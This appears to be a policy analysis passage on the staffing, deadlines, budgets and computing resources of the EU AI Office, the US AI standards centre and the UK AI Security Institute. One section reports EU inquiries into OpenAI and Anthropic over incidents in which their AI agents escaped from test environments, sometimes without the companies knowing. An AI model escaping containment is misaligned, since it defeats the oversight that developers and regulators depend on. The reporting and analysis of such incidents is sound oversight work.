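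The timetable slipped as well. The proposal's 2026 budget covered 48 outside staff for six months, which implies that they would start around July. They included 43 contract agents, who are employees on fixed-term contracts, and five national experts on loan. Ten of the 48 posts were to come from existing staff. But the European Commission's recruitment notice that July, *Call CNECT RL AI/2026/FG III-IV* (2026), offered approximately 40 contract jobs "over the year 2027", with applications closing on 8 September. The new staff will therefore arrive six to 18 months later than planned.

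The 38 posts in the proposal and the roughly 40 in the notice are very likely the same batch. The small difference might come from rounding, or a couple of the hires might replace people who are leaving. If the notice includes many replacements, the office will grow by fewer than 40 people.

The notice also covers four jobs: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The Commission will divide recruits between A.2 and A.3 according to their strengths and the office's needs. If half of the recruits joined the safety unit and half of those were technology specialists, the unit would gain 20 people, ten of whom could test models.

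The Commission planned a modest €4.9 million for the 48 outside staff in 2027, or about €101,000 each, and meant to take it from other parts of the EU's Digital Europe programme. The posts therefore don't depend on new money from member states, which makes them safer than the US centre's requested increase. The Commission will probably find it harder to recruit the staff than to fund them.

### Why posts stay empty

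Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Transformer found that recent jobs at the EU AI Office paid between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, told Transformer that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that rigid pay scales leave managers little room to offer more. EU staff law sets those scales, and they are unlikely to change within a one-to-three-year forecast.

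The contracts are a further drawback. Advertisements on EU Bubble Jobs show the usual terms for the higher grade of contract agent. A post at the Joint Research Centre, another Commission department, offered 36 months, renewable up to a maximum of six years, and a basic salary of €4,449 to €6,445 a month. Someone who leaves a secure job for the AI Office on these terms has to start planning their next move almost immediately.

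Permanent posts pay better but take longer to get. In September 2026 the EU's recruitment office opened a competition for 494 administrators, 240 of them AI specialists, with pay starting at €8,911 a month, according to insider.gr's *Κομισιόν*. Applicants sit reasoning tests, then a test in their field and a written exam. The 240 AI places are for EU bodies in general, so adding them to a forecast for the AI Office would be wrong, though the competition could give some of the Office's contract staff a reason to stay in Brussels.

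Nationality and language rules shrink the pool further. The office's staff must be EU citizens, and Transformer reported that pressure to balance the 27 nationalities had slowed hiring. Baneth suspected an unspoken political preference rather than a fixed quota. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026) vacancy, for a post in A.2, does refer to a list of underrepresented member states. Contract agents also need thorough knowledge of one EU language and satisfactory knowledge of another, which rules out engineers who speak only English. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that Europe had very little AI talent, and that many of these people had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. The UK institute, by contrast, accepts nearly all nationalities for many of its technical jobs.

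The AI Office's hiring procedure has also been slow. Its first call for technology specialists closed on 27 March 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. Recruitment was still under way 260 days later, on 12 December, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. By autumn 2025, two rounds of hiring in 2024 had produced 27 technology specialists.

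Senior posts took even longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head until December 2025, and the office appointed its lead scientific adviser about 19 months after applications closed, based on the dates in Transformer and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The 260 days are a minimum for one complete hiring round. Counted from the deadline of 8 September 2026, they end in late May 2027. A few recruits may start sooner, since the Commission has run this kind of call before, but it is too optimistic to forecast that the new staff will be testing models in spring 2027.

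### The case for 160 staff

Outside groups argue that the office would be far too small even if it filled every post. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Touzet thought the work would probably need more than 150 people. Voss had asked for over 200 staff across A.2 and A.3 by the end of 2025.

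Part of their reasoning is that the office's work covers many subjects. It needs separate specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, as well as lawyers who can take a case through to a fine and people who follow the market. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities, and the 2026 amendments have added more.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a proper evaluation takes two specialists in each of four risk areas three months, and the office wants to evaluate 20 models a year. That would require 20 × 8 × 0.25, or 40 full-time people, which is the entire safety unit, leaving no one to read companies' documents, answer complaints or write decisions. Evaluating ten models would take half the unit. Much of the case for 160 therefore depends on how many models the office should examine itself.

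Voss also made two comparisons to support the request. In December 2024 the UK institute had more than 150 people and no law to enforce, and the Commission had promised 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The comparisons are inexact because the UK institute does a lot of research and the platform law covers a different industry. But they show that governments have been willing to pay for offices of this size, so 160 is not an extravagant request.

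The Commission has argued that the office is stronger than the number suggests. Virkkunen pointed to the technical backgrounds of the safety unit's staff, support from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the legal powers the office would gain in August 2026. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent scientific experts. In the staffing statement of November 2025, the Commission judged current staff levels "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision" and asked for more people because the scope was growing. In effect, the Commission was saying that the office already had enough people to supervise general-purpose models.

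The panel is probably the best part of this answer, since outside experts can carry out evaluations without becoming Commission employees. But Christoph warned that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and the qualified ones have well-paid alternatives.

How far the office is from 160 depends on who counts as supervisory staff. If only the safety unit's 36 people count, the office would have to add 124 by the end of 2030, or 2.3 a month. If the 71 people in both units count, it would have to add 89, or 1.7 a month. The entire office grew at roughly that slower pace between autumn 2025 and June 2026, so the target is within reach only if nearly all of its growth goes to these two units. Headlines that compare 36 with 160 make the task look harder than it is, because supervision also requires lawyers, most of whom work in A.2.

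### The American hiring surge and its reversal

The US government hired AI staff faster than the EU, but then also lost them faster. On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly, and the federal personnel office let them skip parts of the normal hiring process. By July 2024, the White House reported more than 200 AI hires across the government. In the same months, the EU was still processing applications from its first call.

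Faster hiring came with less job security. Some recruits came on fellowships or fixed terms of a year or two. Others had permanent jobs but were on probation, which usually lasts one year in the US civil service and two years for many people hired outside the normal competitive process. During probation, an agency can dismiss employees quickly, and they have few rights of appeal.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and froze federal hiring. In February his administration told agencies to dismiss probationary staff. Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 people and that the AI Safety Institute would be among the offices worst affected. The institute was especially vulnerable because it was only 15 months old, so anyone it had hired from outside the government with a two-year probation was still on probation.

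NIST dismissed dozens of people in early March. The February report was right that cuts were coming but greatly overstated their size. Later in March, federal judges ordered agencies to reinstate many of the people they had dismissed, and in April higher courts suspended those orders. A headcount from that spring would have been almost meaningless, because some people were dismissed, reinstated and dismissed again within weeks.

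Staff tenure matters because an order to dismiss everyone on probation can remove very different shares of staff from offices with the same headcount. Suppose two offices each have 50 staff, and new recruits serve one year of probation. The first hired ten people a year for five years, so ten are on probation. The second hired all 50 in the past year. The order would remove 20 per cent of the first office's staff and all of the second's, closing it.

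The centre survived, but it is small. The 34 posts in the 2027 request would cost about $470,000 each, including equipment and contracts. At that rate, the centre's existing budget would support about 23 people. The estimate is rough because NIST can lend the centre staff from its other AI work, and the centre may spend its existing budget differently.

The plan to move three senior officials to the White House would remove about one in eight of the centre's staff, and probably a larger share of its experience. Kratsios's complaint about private-sector pay suggests that replacing them would be slow. If Congress did provide the whole increase, the centre would have to more than double its staff, and most of the new people would be on probation or fixed terms for at least a year. The centre would then be most vulnerable to a change of policy just as its nominal capacity was greatest.

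The EU office faces a slower version of the same problem. Its contract staff are less exposed to a sudden political order, but their contracts expire on predictable dates. If the office uses the standard terms, people who started in early 2025 will need renewals in early 2028 and will reach the six-year limit in early 2031. The office would then have to replace its first technical recruits just after the date by which the think tanks want it to have 160 people. At least two of its staff had already left for the UK institute by autumn 2025, according to Transformer.

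### Counting people in post

A fill rate depends heavily on the number of posts used to calculate it. In August 2026 the AI Office had about 145 staff, which was more than the 140 announced in 2024 but 91 per cent of the 160 planned for the end of 2025. If the 40 jobs advertised for 2027 were counted as extra posts on top of its current staff, the fill rate would be 78 per cent.

The fill rate can also stay the same while an office loses staff. Suppose an office has 30 authorised posts and fills 24, a rate of 80 per cent. If the government then dismisses eight people and abolishes ten posts, the office has lost a third of its staff but still fills 80 per cent of its posts (16 of 20).

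Advertised vacancies have a similar flaw, because an office may advertise 40 jobs when it is growing or when 40 people have left. Even a healthy office has some empty posts. Their average number is roughly the size of the office, times the share of staff who leave each year, times the years it takes to replace them. If 15 per cent of the 71 people in A.2 and A.3 left each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, and replacing them took 260 days, about eight posts would be empty at any time. If replacing them took three months, fewer than three posts would be empty, and the office would have about five more people without new money.

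The most useful figures are the number of people in post in each unit, the time to hire and the number of departures. Units A.2 and A.3 had 71 people in July 2026, and filling all 40 advertised jobs with no departures would bring them to 111 by the end of 2027. That total may be too high, because the office gained only about 20 of a planned 35 people, net of departures, in the eleven months to August 2026. Applying the same ratio to the 40 jobs gives a gain of about 23 and a total of about 94.

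That estimate could be too low, because the 2027 round has a longer timetable and the Commission has already set out the funding for it. The estimate rests on a single previous round, so anything from 85 to 111 would be unsurprising. The first recruits should have been in post for a few months by autumn 2027, which will allow an early check. If the two units still have fewer than 80 people then, the office will probably miss its own plan again, and reaching 160 by 2030 would require it to hire faster than it ever has.

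## Legal mandates and deadlines

Legal deadlines can slip, but they look like firmer evidence of future capacity than the Commission's own staffing plan for the EU AI Office. They are written into law and public years ahead, whereas nobody can take the office to court for missing the staffing plan. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, two years before the office was due to gain its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The office gained those powers on schedule, but much of the other work that the Act required was late, and legislators moved two of the Act's most important dates.

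### The AI Act's timetable

| Date in the 2024 Act | What was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring, apply | Applied on time |
| 2 May 2025 | A code of practice for general-purpose models is ready | Published 10 July 2025 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models apply | Applied on time |
| 2 August 2025 | Member states name enforcement authorities and report their resources | Late in many states |
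| 2 February 2026 | The Commission issues guidelines on which systems count as high-risk | Missed |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Began on time |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems apply | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products apply | Moved to 2 August 2028 |

Five of these eight dates only bring a rule or power into force, which doesn't require anyone to finish any work first, and three of the five took effect on time. The other three dates required someone to deliver something (a code, a set of guidelines, a working authority), and all three deliveries were late. The record is short, but it suggests asking whether a date depends on someone finishing work first.

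Member states' failure to name their authorities had the widest effects. Each government had to choose the bodies that would enforce most of the Act and report those bodies' funding and staff to the Commission. A year after the deadline for doing so, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still noted that enforcement would depend on states ensuring that their authorities were "properly designated and adequately resourced".

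The missed deadline mattered little for frontier models, though. The AI Office has sole authority over the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so it could start work without waiting for 27 governments. The delay mattered much more for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, because national bodies supervise most of them.

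The Act set no date for creating the office's scientific panel, which can alert the office to dangerous models. The provisions for the panel applied from 2 August 2025, but it first met only shortly before enforcement began a year later. The Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society, first met on 19 June 2026, according to WKO's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026). Both bodies existed by the time the office could use them, but neither had any experience.

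The amending law that postponed the high-risk duties, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have applied, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025, so forecasters had more than eight months' warning that the date might move. Official assurances were a worse guide, since the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had ruled out any pause or grace period in July 2025, when companies were asking for a delay.

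Delays in the preparatory work were a better signal than those assurances. Without technical standards, companies could not easily show that they complied, and without national authorities, nobody would have checked. A forecaster who tracked both through 2025 would have had good reason to doubt the August 2026 date for high-risk systems but to trust it for the AI Office's powers.

### The first information requests

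The AI Office used its new powers within weeks of gaining them. The date was 29 August 2026 according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' notes, or 24 August according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers.

The earlier date is almost certainly right. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on Wednesday 26 August, quoted Virkkunen on powers that the Commission had first used that week. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen from the weekend of Saturday the 29th, which may explain the later date. The office therefore first used its powers 22 days after gaining them.

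The requests covered safety and copyright. The Commission sent the safety questions to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

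It is unclear how many companies were questioned about safety. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, gave the same figure for all the requests together, which went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Regnier also used it for both subjects, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Either way, the number of safety requests was probably much smaller than 30, since few companies make models advanced enough to fall under the strictest rules.

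A company's absence from the list is also weak evidence about its conduct. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. The Act's duties on providers began in August 2025, but the power to enforce them came only in August 2026. During that year, according to a Commission Q&A page, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions with them about managing risks. Those discussions helped the office decide whom to question formally.

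The quick start therefore resulted partly from how legislators phased in the Act. A serious cyber incident, the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July, may also have sped it up. But the copyright questions were unrelated to the attack, and the Commission would probably have sent them anyway.

The Commission titled its formal requests "Simple request for information", but Euractiv reported that companies must answer them, and that the Commission can send a second request and then fine a company that still does not reply. Mondaq puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request at the full 3 per cent or €15 million, which matches Article 101 as adopted in 2024. Christoph's lower figure for withheld documents or access is therefore probably wrong.

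### From questions to a possible investigation

The Commission at first refused to name the companies it was questioning. By October it had confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen announced this to reporters in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

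Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from early December, dates the questions about the incidents to October. Both accounts could be right if the Commission asked twice, and KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* mentions two requests to each company, with replies on 24 November. No other outlet seems to have reported that date, so it needs some caution.

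Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. In mid-October, however, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was already investigating the two companies. A forecaster who counted that report as the start of formal proceedings would have recorded them at least six weeks too early.

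Constantin reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The argument against is that the Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and the agents escaped during internal testing. The argument in favour is that Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development too. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that view is rejected, the office's power will not have covered the case it most wanted to examine.

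Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But the reports did not give her an overall picture, and she had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies, which can only report what they know, were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

None of these steps required the office to test a model. In mid-September the Commission was still building secure environments for examining the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). During 2026 it also consulted on a draft regulation for evaluations and fines. The law firm CMS described provisions in the draft for appointing independent experts and for access to source code, a model's trained parameters and the machines that run the model. The office gained the right to evaluate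 models on schedule, but the secure environments and detailed procedures came later.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, gave the US government far more tasks with deadlines than the AI Act gave the European Commission. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI counted 150 requirements in the order (*By the Numbers*, 2023), and most of those with deadlines were due within a year. Agencies had to write guidance, hire AI specialists, study risks and collect information from the developers of the largest models.

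The White House announced 90, 180 and 270 days after the executive order on AI that agencies had finished everything due so far. On 30 October 2024 it reported that they had completed every task for the first year on schedule, more than 100 in all. These were the White House's assessments of its own administration, but an outside audit confirmed some of the work. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 of the order's requirements on management and hiring and found that agencies had fully implemented them.

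Agencies sometimes met a deadline with only a draft. The order asked NIST for guidelines on the safety of powerful models within 270 days. On 26 July 2024, the day of the deadline, the US centre published a first draft on preventing the misuse of such models. It was still working on a second draft in January 2025. The first draft was useful to developers, but a forecaster would have been wrong to count it as an established standard.

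The order's strongest provision required the Department of Commerce to make companies report on their training and safety test results if they were training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale above that of any model known at the time. Commerce used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had begun to compel these reports. In September the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting, but had not finished it when the presidency changed hands.

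President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything that agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. The Defense Production Act remained law, but the Commerce Department was no longer under presidential order to use it to require reports from AI developers.

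More of the administrative work survived. NIST's July 2024 guidance on generative AI stayed in circulation. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced its Biden-era rules on how agencies use AI, but kept chief AI officers and public lists of AI systems in use. Trump's order had given the office 60 days to revise those rules, and it took 70. The US centre also survived, and some of the people agencies had hired stayed.

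Agencies met nearly every deadline, but this was a poor predictor of what oversight of frontier models would exist two years later. Presidents can set deadlines that agencies are likely to meet, because presidents choose the tasks and can dismiss the people in charge. They can cancel the work just as easily. An order also cannot provide new money, and this one, like most, applied only as far as existing appropriations allowed.

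A deadline in a statute is harder to move than one in an executive order, because a statute cannot be undone with one signature and opponents of the deadline have to work in public. Statutory deadlines can still change, as the EU AI Act's did, but that took eight months, a proposal from the Commission, and the agreement of the European Parliament and member states.

### Drug reviews finished just before the deadline

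An office can also meet its deadline by doing the work less well. The best-known evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund reviewers, and in return the FDA accepts target times for its decisions. During the period that most of the research covers, the targets were 10 or 12 months for ordinary applications and six months for urgent ones.

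Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before review deadlines. They then compared what happened once patients were using drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with what happened for drugs approved at other times.

| Problem after approval | Odds ratio for approvals just before the deadline | 95 per cent confidence interval |
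|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Given a severe ("black-box") warning | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| At least one dosage form discontinued by the maker | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

With an odds ratio of 5.5, if 2 per cent of the other drugs were later withdrawn, about 10 per cent of those approved just before the deadline would be. The intervals are very wide because withdrawals are rare, so the true effect on withdrawals could be anything from slight to very large.

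FDA staff disputed the results in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple (2008) argued that some drugs were in the wrong group and that the agency's own records did not support the link. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected errors but defended their main conclusion. Because so few drugs were withdrawn, moving a handful between groups can change the result, so the original odds ratios are best treated as upper-end estimates.

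*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter et al., 2012) used a richer dataset and again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that these approvals had more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut into the last stage of deliberation. Carpenter led both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

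Even if the data are right, reviewers may finish easy applications early and leave hard ones until the last weeks. The drugs approved just before the deadline would then be riskier even if the deadline did not affect the quality of the review. The bunching of approvals just before the deadline is strong evidence that deadlines change when an agency decides, but the evidence that they make its decisions worse is weaker.

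Drug reviews got faster under the targets. The GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve an ordinary new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. But the fees also paid for hundreds of extra staff over the same period, so nobody can separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the money.

Deadlines could put more pressure on AI testing offices than on the FDA. When the FDA misses a target, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under the Gottheimer bill, a developer could release its model once the government's time ran out. An office that needed longer for a full test would probably run a partial one to have a result in time, and its record of on-time reviews would not show that it had examined less.

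### How often agencies miss the date

Researchers who counted statutory deadlines found that US agencies met a much smaller share of them than the White House reported for Biden's order. *Statutory Deadlines in Environmental Legislation* (1985), by the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met about 14 per cent of the deadlines Congress had set for it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required regulators to write hundreds of rules. The law firm Davis Polk reported in July 2013 that 279 of the Act's deadlines had passed and that regulators had met 107 of them (38 per cent) with final rules.

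Regulators finished many of the Dodd-Frank rules in the years after they missed the deadlines. In the United States, someone harmed by a delay can sue, and a court can order the agency to act. These lawsuits often lead to a new timetable and sometimes pull staff away from more important work that nobody has sued over.

Deadlines seem to speed agencies up somewhat. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) analysed about two decades of federal rulemaking and found that agencies acted somewhat faster when a statute set a date. These agencies were also more likely to skip the usual public comment on a draft. As with the bunching of drug approvals, agencies saved time by cutting back a step meant to improve the decision.

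The gap between 14 or 38 per cent and the nearly 100 per cent claimed for the executive order is probably due more to the tasks than to the officials. Most of Biden's deadlines asked for a report, a plan, a draft or a meeting. The environmental and financial laws mostly asked for binding rules, which need evidence, public consultation and a text that can survive a lawsuit. The AI Act's late deliverables are similarly difficult to binding rules, because setting up a national authority or writing a technical standard requires many people to agree.

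When a US statute requires a difficult rule by a fixed date, a reasonable starting estimate is a 15 to 40 per cent chance that the agency will meet the deadline. For a report that the White House wants, a reasonable starting estimate is a 90 per cent chance that it will be finished on time, but a much lower chance that it will change what the government can do. These estimates come from a few laws in particular periods, and a small agency with one simple task could easily do better.

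### Duty, power and money

A legal mandate can impose a duty on an office, give it a power over others, or provide money. Most of the mandates here did only one or two of these, though news reports often treat a new law as if it did all three.

| Mandate | Duty | Power | Money | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, national authorities | Yes | Yes, once states set them up | None from the Act | Late in many states |
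| AI Act, AI Office | Yes | Yes | Moved from other EU spending | First formal requests after 22 days |
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Borrowed from a 1950 law | None | Tasks declared complete; reporting scheme ended with the order |
| US drug reviews after 1992 | Yes | Already in place | Fees from companies | Faster decisions, with a disputed cost to safety |

The legal power to demand information was the best predictor of formal action against companies. The EU's AI Office had been talking to developers for a year before it gained this power in August 2026, and it used the power almost immediately. Even in the United States, the only provision that obtained information from unwilling developers relied on a power Congress had granted long before.

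Legal powers were a weaker predictor of how much an office could examine. The AI Office could send questionnaires well before it was equipped to evaluate models, and when it can do so will depend on its 2027 recruits, the draft rules on evaluations and the new test environments. American drug reviewers, by contrast, already had a working system when the fees arrived, so extra money could lead to more decisions fairly quickly.

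Duties without power or money mostly produced documents. Some were good, and a report can later lead to a budget or a law. But member states that had to name an authority but received no money for it were slow to do so, and the order's duties ended when the president who imposed them left office.

The lack of a statute can also mislead forecasters. The UK and US offices tested models without one, so a forecaster who expected no testing until legislation passed would have been wrong in both countries. The bill to put the US centre into law would secure its existence more than it would expand what it can do, because the centre has already tested models without a statute and the bill would give it no power to compel developers.

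The AI Act's next important date for frontier oversight is 2 August 2027. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* explains that models already on the market before August 2025 must comply by then. The date only extends existing rules to older models, so it will probably hold unless legislators reopen the Act. Whether the AI Office will have evaluated a frontier model itself by then is much harder to predict, and the recruitment round and draft evaluation rules are better evidence of that than the legal deadline.

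## Money and computing power at the UK institute

Since 2023 the UK institute has had funding and a government promise of priority on the country's largest AI computers, but no legal powers like those the EU AI Office gained in August 2026. Its funding plans have been steady, but the computers came late, and the institute was testing models before the main machine was ready.

### A budget planned to 2030

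The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government launched in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), claimed in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that no other nation was investing more in such a body.

In June 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the institute in her Spending Review, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* listed the sum among the gains in a settlement it described as a boost for DSIT. In October, DSIT (2025) published research budgets to 2030 that spread the £240 million evenly over four financial years from April 2026. That is £60 million a year, down from £66 million in 2025/26.

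The pledge was therefore a 9 per cent cut in cash terms. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, 16 per cent less than the institute had that year. According to a footnote, the money is meant to "maintain current operations". In the same table, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, goes from £184 million to £400 million.

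The £240 million is good evidence that the institute will continue at about its present size, but it does not indicate growth. It also covers a much longer period than the US centre's funding, which Congress decides a year at a time. However, DSIT described the figures as a guide that may not match what it spends, and it can move money between years or away from programmes that underspend.

In November 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still gave its funding as £66 million per financial year. The page is probably out of date, though a top-up is possible. The institute's parent department seems to have changed. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, places the AI minister in the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade". A reorganisation doesn't cancel a funding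 settlement, but new ministers can reopen one, so funding for the later years is less certain than for 2027/28.

### Technical staff

In February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to its chair (Hogarth 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). By May it had more than 30 (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*). It had grown by about two researchers a month and needed to add three or four a month to reach the target. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff, but its public counts don't show when it passed the target.

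The share of staff who are technical is harder to establish, because the institute gives no total alongside its figure of 100 technical staff. Voss's figure of more than 150 people in December 2024 covered all staff, including policy and operations. If the total is still near 150, about two-thirds are technical, and if it has grown to 200, about half are. The institute has nearly three times as many technical staff as the EU's AI Safety unit has total staff, though many of them do research that the EU unit does not do.

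Hogarth preferred to measure the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. This total reflects seniority, which a headcount misses, but outsiders cannot check it and one veteran can change it noticeably. Senior hires came early. Geoffrey Irving, who had led an alignment team at Google DeepMind, joined as a research director about seven months after the taskforce began recruiting. The EU AI Office took far longer to appoint its lead scientific adviser.

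### Six times or eight times the US budget

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute's funding at almost six times that of the US centre. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News put the US centre's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. The two articles counted different things, so comparing their figures doesn't show that the gap widened by a third in four months.

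Transformer put the US centre's funding at about $15 million for the year, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. The AP counted only the $10 million from Congress. Neither article gives the British figure in pounds, so the possible ratios below assume an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| UK budget used | US centre at $10m | US centre at $15m |
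|---|---|---|
| £60m (about $80m) | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| £66m (about $88m) | 8.8 | 5.9 |

"Almost six" matches a calculation that uses £66 million and includes the loan, while "one-eighth" matches one that uses £60 million and excludes it. The articles therefore probably also used British figures from different years, 2025/26 and 2026/27. Most of the difference between the two ratios comes from the loan.

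The $15 million figure is better for estimating what the US centre can do this year, but $10 million is better for forecasting two or three years ahead, because the loan is temporary. Both ratios probably overstate the gap in testing, because the UK institute also funds other work. The AI Security Institute says it is mobilising more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. In February 2026 it reported that its Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, had reached £27 million, including partners' contributions.

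The US centre can also draw on the rest of NIST's AI programme. The UK budget is only about 1.4 times the whole $56 million that NIST had for AI in 2026, although much of that programme has nothing to do with testing frontier models. If Congress provided the $27 million requested for the centre in 2027, the UK budget would be about three times the centre's.

### What testers need computers for

Advanced AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and the usual unit of computing power is the GPU hour, or one chip working for one hour. The number of GPU hours an evaluator needs depends on who holds the model. If the developer keeps it on its own servers, the testers send it tasks over a network and need only ordinary computers to run the test environments. Most of the computing happens on the developer's chips, and the testers may pay for usage or receive it free. If the model is open-weight,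 the testers have to obtain the chips themselves.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more computing power than lists of questions do. Evaluators usually limit how much computing power an agent may use on each task. In a 2026 post, the AI Security Institute reported that raising these limits changes measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve, and how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance. An institute short of computing power may therefore underestimate a model without knowing it.

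Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that testers give an open-weight model 200 tasks, with five attempts at each and four GPU hours per attempt. The test would take 4,000 GPU hours. At 40 GPU hours per attempt, it would take 40,000. The basic route for applying to use Britain's national AI machines offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

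Research can need even more computing power, because it sometimes involves training models from scratch. A supercomputer is hardest to replace for this work.

A testing team can use a promised machine only after someone builds it and opens it to users, and an allocation committee or official assigns the team hours. The team then has to use those hours before they expire. According to Isambard-AI's documentation, project leaders must use their hours within a fixed period, and there is no general access for development or trial runs.

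Security rules can also prevent the most important work. DSIT's founding paper argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), a paper on Isambard-AI's access system, says that only "Official", the lowest of Britain's three security classifications, applies to the machine. The institute therefore could not run a test containing secret material there, however much computing time it had.

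### Isambard-AI

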